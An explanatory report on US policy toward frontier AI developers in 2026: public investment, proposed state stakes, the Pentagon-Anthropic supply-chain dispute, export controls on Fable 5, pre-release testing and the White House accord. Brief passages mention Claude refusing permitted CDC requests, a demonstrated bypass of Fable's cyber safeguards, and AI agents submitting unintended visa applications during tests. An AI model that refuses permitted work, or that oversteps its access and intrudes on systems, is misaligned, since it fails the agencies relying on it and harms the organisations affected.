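Most of the money allocated so far is for power generation. The first round of projects, in February 2026, included $33 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at Portsmouth, Ohio, where SoftBank also plans a very large data centre. A crude oil terminal and a synthetic diamond factory account for less than $3 billion. The second round, in March, set aside up to $40 billion for small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama and up to $33 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. Together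 these power projects come to about $106 billion, almost a fifth of Japan's pledge. The plants will take years to build, and the Japanese lenders pay out as construction proceeds.

South Korea negotiated more protection. Its November 2025 memorandum reserves $150 billion for shipbuilding and limits cash payments from the other $200 billion to $20 billion a year. Seoul can ask to delay a payment that would destabilise its currency. The American president still chooses the projects, but they are supposed to be commercially viable, and profits from one can offset losses on another.

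Trump threatened in January 2026 to raise tariffs on South Korea because its parliament had not passed the law needed to carry out the investment deal. Parliament passed the law in March, creating a state corporation to make the investments, but no Korean money had gone to American power or AI projects by then. The pledges give the US president unusual influence over where new power plants go, but no say over which AI models the data centres run.

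### A public stake in frontier developers

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was considering public stakes in the largest AI companies. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that Altman had been discussing the idea with officials for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, and Americans would receive part of the returns. OpenAI had published a similar plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April.

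A donation of shares would differ from the Intel deal, in which the government exchanged grants for shares, because the company would receive no cash. To give the government 5%, a company with 100 shares would issue about 5.3 new ones. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, and someone who owned 10% beforehand would own 9.5% afterwards.

The proposals differ mainly in the size of the stake. People in the industry had suggested 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would pay dividends to the public and finance housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies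 unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. According to Wang (2026), OpenAI wanted to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who shares in the industry's profits (*OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*). The talks were at an early stage (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, The Irish Times, 2026). Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies give similar stakes to a government-run fund (*‘Maybe I should do it’*, Mint).

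The idea had not advanced much by the autumn. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising frontier developers. Asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). No agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic was public by early December, and Trump's latest remarks about a new stake concerned Nvidia.

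A 5% stake would give each household less than talk of shared wealth implies. A stake that size in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, or about $385 for each of roughly 130 million American households. If the company paid out 2% of its value in dividends each year, each household would get less than $8. A company that needs all its cash for data centres would probably pay no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares to give people any money.

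The stake would also change the government's incentives. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% holding in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a reason to help the company grow. Officials who stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model would then reduce the value of a fund that pays voters. Yet a 5% stake with ordinary votes would give the government little power to direct the company. Half the shares could give it control, though Congress would have to decide who cast the votes.

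### Too important to fail?

Some critics believe the government would rescue large AI companies in a crisis, whatever it says now. The usual test for whether a company needs rescuing comes from Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* quotes him explaining that banks needed rescuing because the economic damage from a disorderly failure would greatly outweigh the cost of preventing it.

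The four largest spenders are profitable and not close to failing. They could stop most new construction if lenders became nervous. Frontier developers that lose money are more exposed, as are the companies that build data centres for them. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing, Oracle would lose one of its largest customers, and the lenders that financed the buildings might not find another tenant at the same rent.

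Such losses could be large without resembling a bank failure. A bank can collapse in days because depositors and short-term lenders withdraw their money at once. Much data-centre debt runs for many years, so its holders can lose money but cannot suddenly demand repayment. The buildings and chips would also survive a developer's bankruptcy, and a competitor could rent them.

Sacks argues that other developers would replace a failed one. That works if the failure is due to bad management, but the argument is much weaker if demand for AI is lower than expected, because all the developers would then be in trouble at once. They also share a few chip suppliers and many investors. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts the AI industry at about 3.6% of the American economy. A general collapse could cause a recession, and pension savers and lenders would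 press the government to help, as would the companies.

Trump intervened when Nvidia's share price was falling sharply, and the economist Robert Reich says the reinstatement of Jensen Huang shows that Nvidia is already too big to fail. The episode is evidence that the president will act to protect an AI company's leadership and perhaps its share price. But Nvidia was highly profitable and needed no public money, so this is weak evidence that he would spend any to pay an AI company's debts.

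Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a rescue has already begun in less obvious forms. They borrow a distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. Their examples include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and the securities regulator's decision to exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements. These measures help the industry, but "bailout" is too strong a word because most of the companies that benefit are not in distress. The debt exemption deserves more attention than the label, because it makes a future rescue more likely if it spreads risky loans more widely through the financial system.

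Democrats have tried to rule out a federal bailout in advance. On 28 October, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution that opposes federal rescues and would have failed companies go into bankruptcy instead (Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). According to Casar (2026), the resolution covers both AI companies and financial institutions that face collapse because of AI, and calls for help to go to the Americans harmed. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution.

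*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. But the House resolution is not binding, and a Congress facing a crash could still vote for a rescue. Lenders know this, which may be one reason they accept lower interest than they would if they were certain to bear every loss.

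Without new action by Congress, an administration would have limited means to support AI companies. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it could support the market for data-centre debt but could not rescue a single company such as OpenAI. If the president declared AI essential to national defence, he could try to use the Defense Production Act's loans and purchase commitments, but only within the funds Congress had already provided.

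The government could also keep an important AI service running without saving its owners. American bankruptcy law lets a company continue to operate while a court reduces its debts. In 2009 the Treasury financed General Motors through that process, and the old shareholders lost almost everything. If a government department relied on a failing developer's model, officials could pay for the computing until a buyer took over.

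## Defence purchasing and who sets the terms of use

The US government also buys AI from frontier developers, and the Pentagon has pushed harder than any other agency to set the terms of use. In early 2026 it tried to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drop two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk and excluded it from defence work.

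### How the Pentagon buys AI

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. A company gets paid only when officials commit funds to particular work. When the Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract since December 2022. It has a combined ceiling of $9 billion, but the Pentagon committed no money at the start. Military organisations order computing as they need it, and the four companies compete for the orders. Orders had reached roughly $1 billion in 2024.

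Frontier developers need these cloud companies to reach classified users, because the companies run data centres the government has approved for secret and top-secret work. The developer supplies a copy of its model, the cloud company and the Pentagon test it, and the copy then runs on a closed network. According to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter a model after installation or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which also goes through testing.

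Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for everyday unclassified work that at first offered Google's Gemini. The site had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov.

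### How much the Pentagon's money matters

The Pentagon is a small customer for these companies. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. That is 0.7% of the company's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February 2026. For OpenAI, the full $200 million would have been about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would have been about 0.05% of a year's revenue.

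The cloud contract is larger but makes little difference to the companies that share it. If the Pentagon spent the full $9 billion evenly over five and a half years and split it equally among them, each company would get about $400 million a year. Amazon's cloud business sells well over $100 billion of services a year.

These figures leave out sales to defence contractors, which build Claude into products for the government or use it to write software. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect. The company made that estimate for its own lawsuit, but even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The Pentagon therefore had much more influence through other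 companies' purchases than through its own.

### The clause Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During the talks Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

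Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill people. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can already buy some kinds of data about Americans without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of those records into detailed profiles.

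The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier rule out those uses. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called the company in real time. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its limits on use. But Michael was right that calling would be impractical, because officers responding to an attack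 could not wait to reach a supplier.

### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from covered government contracts. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

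The two threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have implied that the military needed Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep. The government never carried out its threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to give up its terms of use or train a different model.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

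The paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memo on 2 March arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. A California judge suspended the measures before her on 26 March. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

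### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the National Security Agency (NSA) and other defence intelligence agencies could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

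OpenAI's limits sound like Anthropic's but leave more to the government. Its ban on use in autonomous weapons applies only where policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy on those weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The company also kept control of its safety software and runs the models only in the cloud, not on weapons. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI has not published the full contract, so it is difficult to judge who is right.

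xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, according to Axios. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow any lawful government purpose. Its contract is said to state that the models are not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

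Anthropic lost most of its bargaining power within about three months because the Pentagon could get comparable models from companies that would not insist on the same terms.

### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

The two courts examined largely the same events and reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
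| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Malicious intent | Required | Not required |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | The government violated Anthropic's right to it | The lack of notice was a harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

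Congress passed the law behind section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that attackers could reach military networks through the global technology supply chain. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the definition covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

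Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because it ends a list of hostile acts. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. According to Mondaq, they held that a developer can manipulate a model without malice, through ordinary training and restrictions on use, if these could deny the government a function it needs.

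Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic would have won on that reading, because the majority did not dispute the California court's finding that the company had no bad motive.

The wording does not clearly settle the disagreement. "Any person" covers more suppliers than "adversary" but does not define manipulation. The majority resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because the case concerned national security, and that deference probably mattered as much as the difference between the two definitions.

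The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence in this, but the appeals court counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation.

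The second incident concerned a military operation abroad. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Lin noted that the company had not acted to stop the use. The appeals court considered the Pentagon's concern more reasonable because of a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

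The evidence that the designation was retaliation for speech is mixed. Michael complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. But Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and had tied it directly to the contract clause. Michael's email of 4 March, which indicated that a deal was close, is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, but it may fit with his mainly wanting a contract term.

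### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

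Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic's chances are better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the designation under section 4713 remained in force.

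### How far the ban reaches

The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. In the California case, the government conceded that no law allowed him to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin found that order unlawful, and her court permanently blocked the designation under section 3252.

Section 4713 applies to work on particular Pentagon contracts. An aircraft maker might have to remove Claude from mission-planning software it sells to the Air Force, but could still use Claude to answer questions from airline customers. Mondaq says contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe considers it necessary for the Pentagon to post a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database to apply the ban broadly, and the Pentagon had not done so by mid-October.

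Many companies may stop using Claude anyway. A contractor that promises not to use Anthropic's products in its work for the Pentagon has to check its own software and its subcontractors'. Dropping Claude altogether can be cheaper than proving that each use is unrelated to defence. Before the March injunction, one Anthropic partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

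The ruling could also affect suppliers outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the Pentagon could now designate a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The judges did not decide either question, but both suppliers could disrupt something the military needs without intending harm.

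### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict or stop funding a military programme, but the public did not elect Amodei. The military also buys from thousands of companies and would struggle to plan operations if each had its own list of forbidden missions. Michael said in November that many companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons, and argued that relying on Claude is a risk if they cannot use it for that work.

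Anthropic bases its case partly on its knowledge of the product. A manufacturer that believes its model will misidentify targets has good reason not to sell it for targeting, even if the customer accepts the risk. Its employees and investors may also object to some uses on moral grounds, and a private company does not normally have to sell to everyone. Amodei acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

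The Pentagon can decide how to fight while Anthropic declines to take part, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The conflict began when officials went further and tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

The Pentagon had a reason to do more than cancel its own agreement, because cancelling would not have removed Claude from products it bought from other companies. The government made this argument in court, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict some subcontractors. An instruction to keep Claude out of particular systems would have addressed the problem more precisely than Hegseth's announcement did.

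The "all lawful uses" standard also has a weakness, because the law barely regulates some of the disputed uses. No US statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. Congress could set limits that bind both the military and its suppliers. Until it does, a contract that permits all lawful uses leaves most decisions about the disputed ones to the executive branch.

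### Which agencies kept using Claude

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's order within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Department of Homeland Security planned to block its employees' access. The March injunction suspended Trump's order but did not require any agency to use Claude again.

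The military took longer to stop using Anthropic's models. It used them to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work, but he did not rule out other uses.

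Other parts of the government became more interested in Anthropic after the designation. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it for defensive work. Amodei met senior White House officials that month, and the California court cited news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defence Department, had begun deploying the model. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In September Anthropic joined a voluntary White House accord on AI safety.

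Anthropic's wider business also survived the dispute. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, when it listed its shares on 19 November. The section 4713 designation was in force at the time. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might have had to accept the Pentagon's clause.

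The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and bar it from defence contracts, but it could not make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and withhold new models. It had little control over the copies the military already held, could not see whether the military was breaking the two bans, and could enforce them only through the contract.

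## Government authority over frontier developers

After the Pentagon failed to change Anthropic's terms, the Commerce Department had more success with a different law, export controls. In June 2026 it ordered the company to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. No federal statute requires a frontier developer to have a model tested or approved before release, so export controls were the closest law available. Most of what the federal government wants from developers, including early access to new models and outside audits, is voluntary.

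### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for selected users. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

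A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The two sides disagree about whether Commerce had a good reason to send it.

Fable has safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computer systems, and someone had found a way around them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account David Sacks gave after leaving his White House post. He said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had demonstrated the bypass. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls only after the company refused.

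Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

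The public evidence does not settle the technical question, because most of it comes from the two sides. Amazon had a financial interest in Fable's success, which makes its alarm harder to dismiss. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is odd if those abilities were the danger.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). For four days, federal officials in effect decided which organisations could use a commercial model.

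The final terms suggest that the government wanted more than a repair. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

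### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security, Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ignoring the letter would have been risky for Anthropic, because wilfully breaking export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

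The order's legal basis was weaker than its penalties suggested. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet barred foreigners of every nationality. A licence is also required only for an export, which inside the United States means the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

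Commerce could reply that access is enough to copy a model through distillation, in which a competitor sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

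Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build, for instance, cyberattack tools. That theory would support a ban on those answers better than a ban on the whole model. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

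Even if the courts accepted Commerce's reading, the power would work only on models that stay on the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and export rules generally exempt published software. The letter also gave officials no control over what Fable did for users who still had access.

### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine new models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other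 trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

The 30-day period therefore comes before the first limited release, not the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 September, officials could start testing it on 2 August. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

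The order also states that nothing in its section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This did not protect Anthropic, because the order leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged, and Commerce used one of them.

An agency's requests carry more weight when it has just used its powers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models before release so they could check for weaknesses. Neither step rested on a statute requiring government testing, but Anthropic made its promise to a department that could switch Fable off again.

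Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress writes into law and that is based on technical facts. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in June. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's proposal would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A statute would probably give officials more power than they have now, but it would also specify what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

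### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

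According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies can choose their own auditors because the accord creates no government-appointed one, and it sets no common testing method. The four layers do not require companies to publish the audit findings or give them to the government. Two auditors could therefore approve similar models after very different tests, and outsiders may not find out.

The signatories agreed on some deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is looser, since the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). TNOnline's *Gigantes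 de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that they also promised to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December and to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The accord sets no fine for a company that has no auditor on 1 January and provides no way to take its models off the market. Trump has called the commitments "morally binding", so the penalty is mostly embarrassment. Other laws could still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming to have passed an audit would get a company into more trouble than admitting it had missed the deadline. Shareholders could also sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

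### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reporting

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the securities regulator, chairs it. The vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times, are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, government personnel chief Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who signed the memo against Anthropic in March. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

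The group has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement, or about 12 February if it began when the group adopted its charter in mid-October. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The group will also study risks to finance, energy, transport, farming and water.

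The Super Intelligence Force's most concrete task is to consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members have already told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the group can only recommend a legal duty, which Congress or an agency with the right powers would have to create.

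To support mandatory reporting, Clayton cited an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to stop it happening again. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. Such responsibility still depends on existing laws, such as those against computer intrusion, which can be hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion.

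States have gone further than the federal government in requiring developers to report safety incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). If it overrode these two laws before any federal duty existed, developers would have fewer legal obligations than they do now.

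The president might be able to require reports from frontier developers without a new law. In a 2023 executive order, Joe Biden used the information-gathering powers in the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He or a successor could issue a similar one as long as Congress keeps the Act in force, but a developer could challenge it in court.

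Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of a draft federal AI law, said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. She has a point about enforcement, because a later president could dissolve the group in a day. But its members control agencies with real powers over Anthropic and its competitors, so these companies have good reason to cooperate before the report appears.

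### The Genesis Mission

The government also has its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build a national platform for AI in science. The platform is meant to connect the department's 17 national laboratories so that researchers can train models on federal scientific data and use them to plan experiments that robots carry out. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

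The budget is too small to support that comparison. The order itself provided no money. The department announced about $320 million of investments in December 2025 and offered another $293 million for research teams in March 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend as much as these two rounds in about seven hours, though the rounds are not the whole budget and exclude the main supercomputers.

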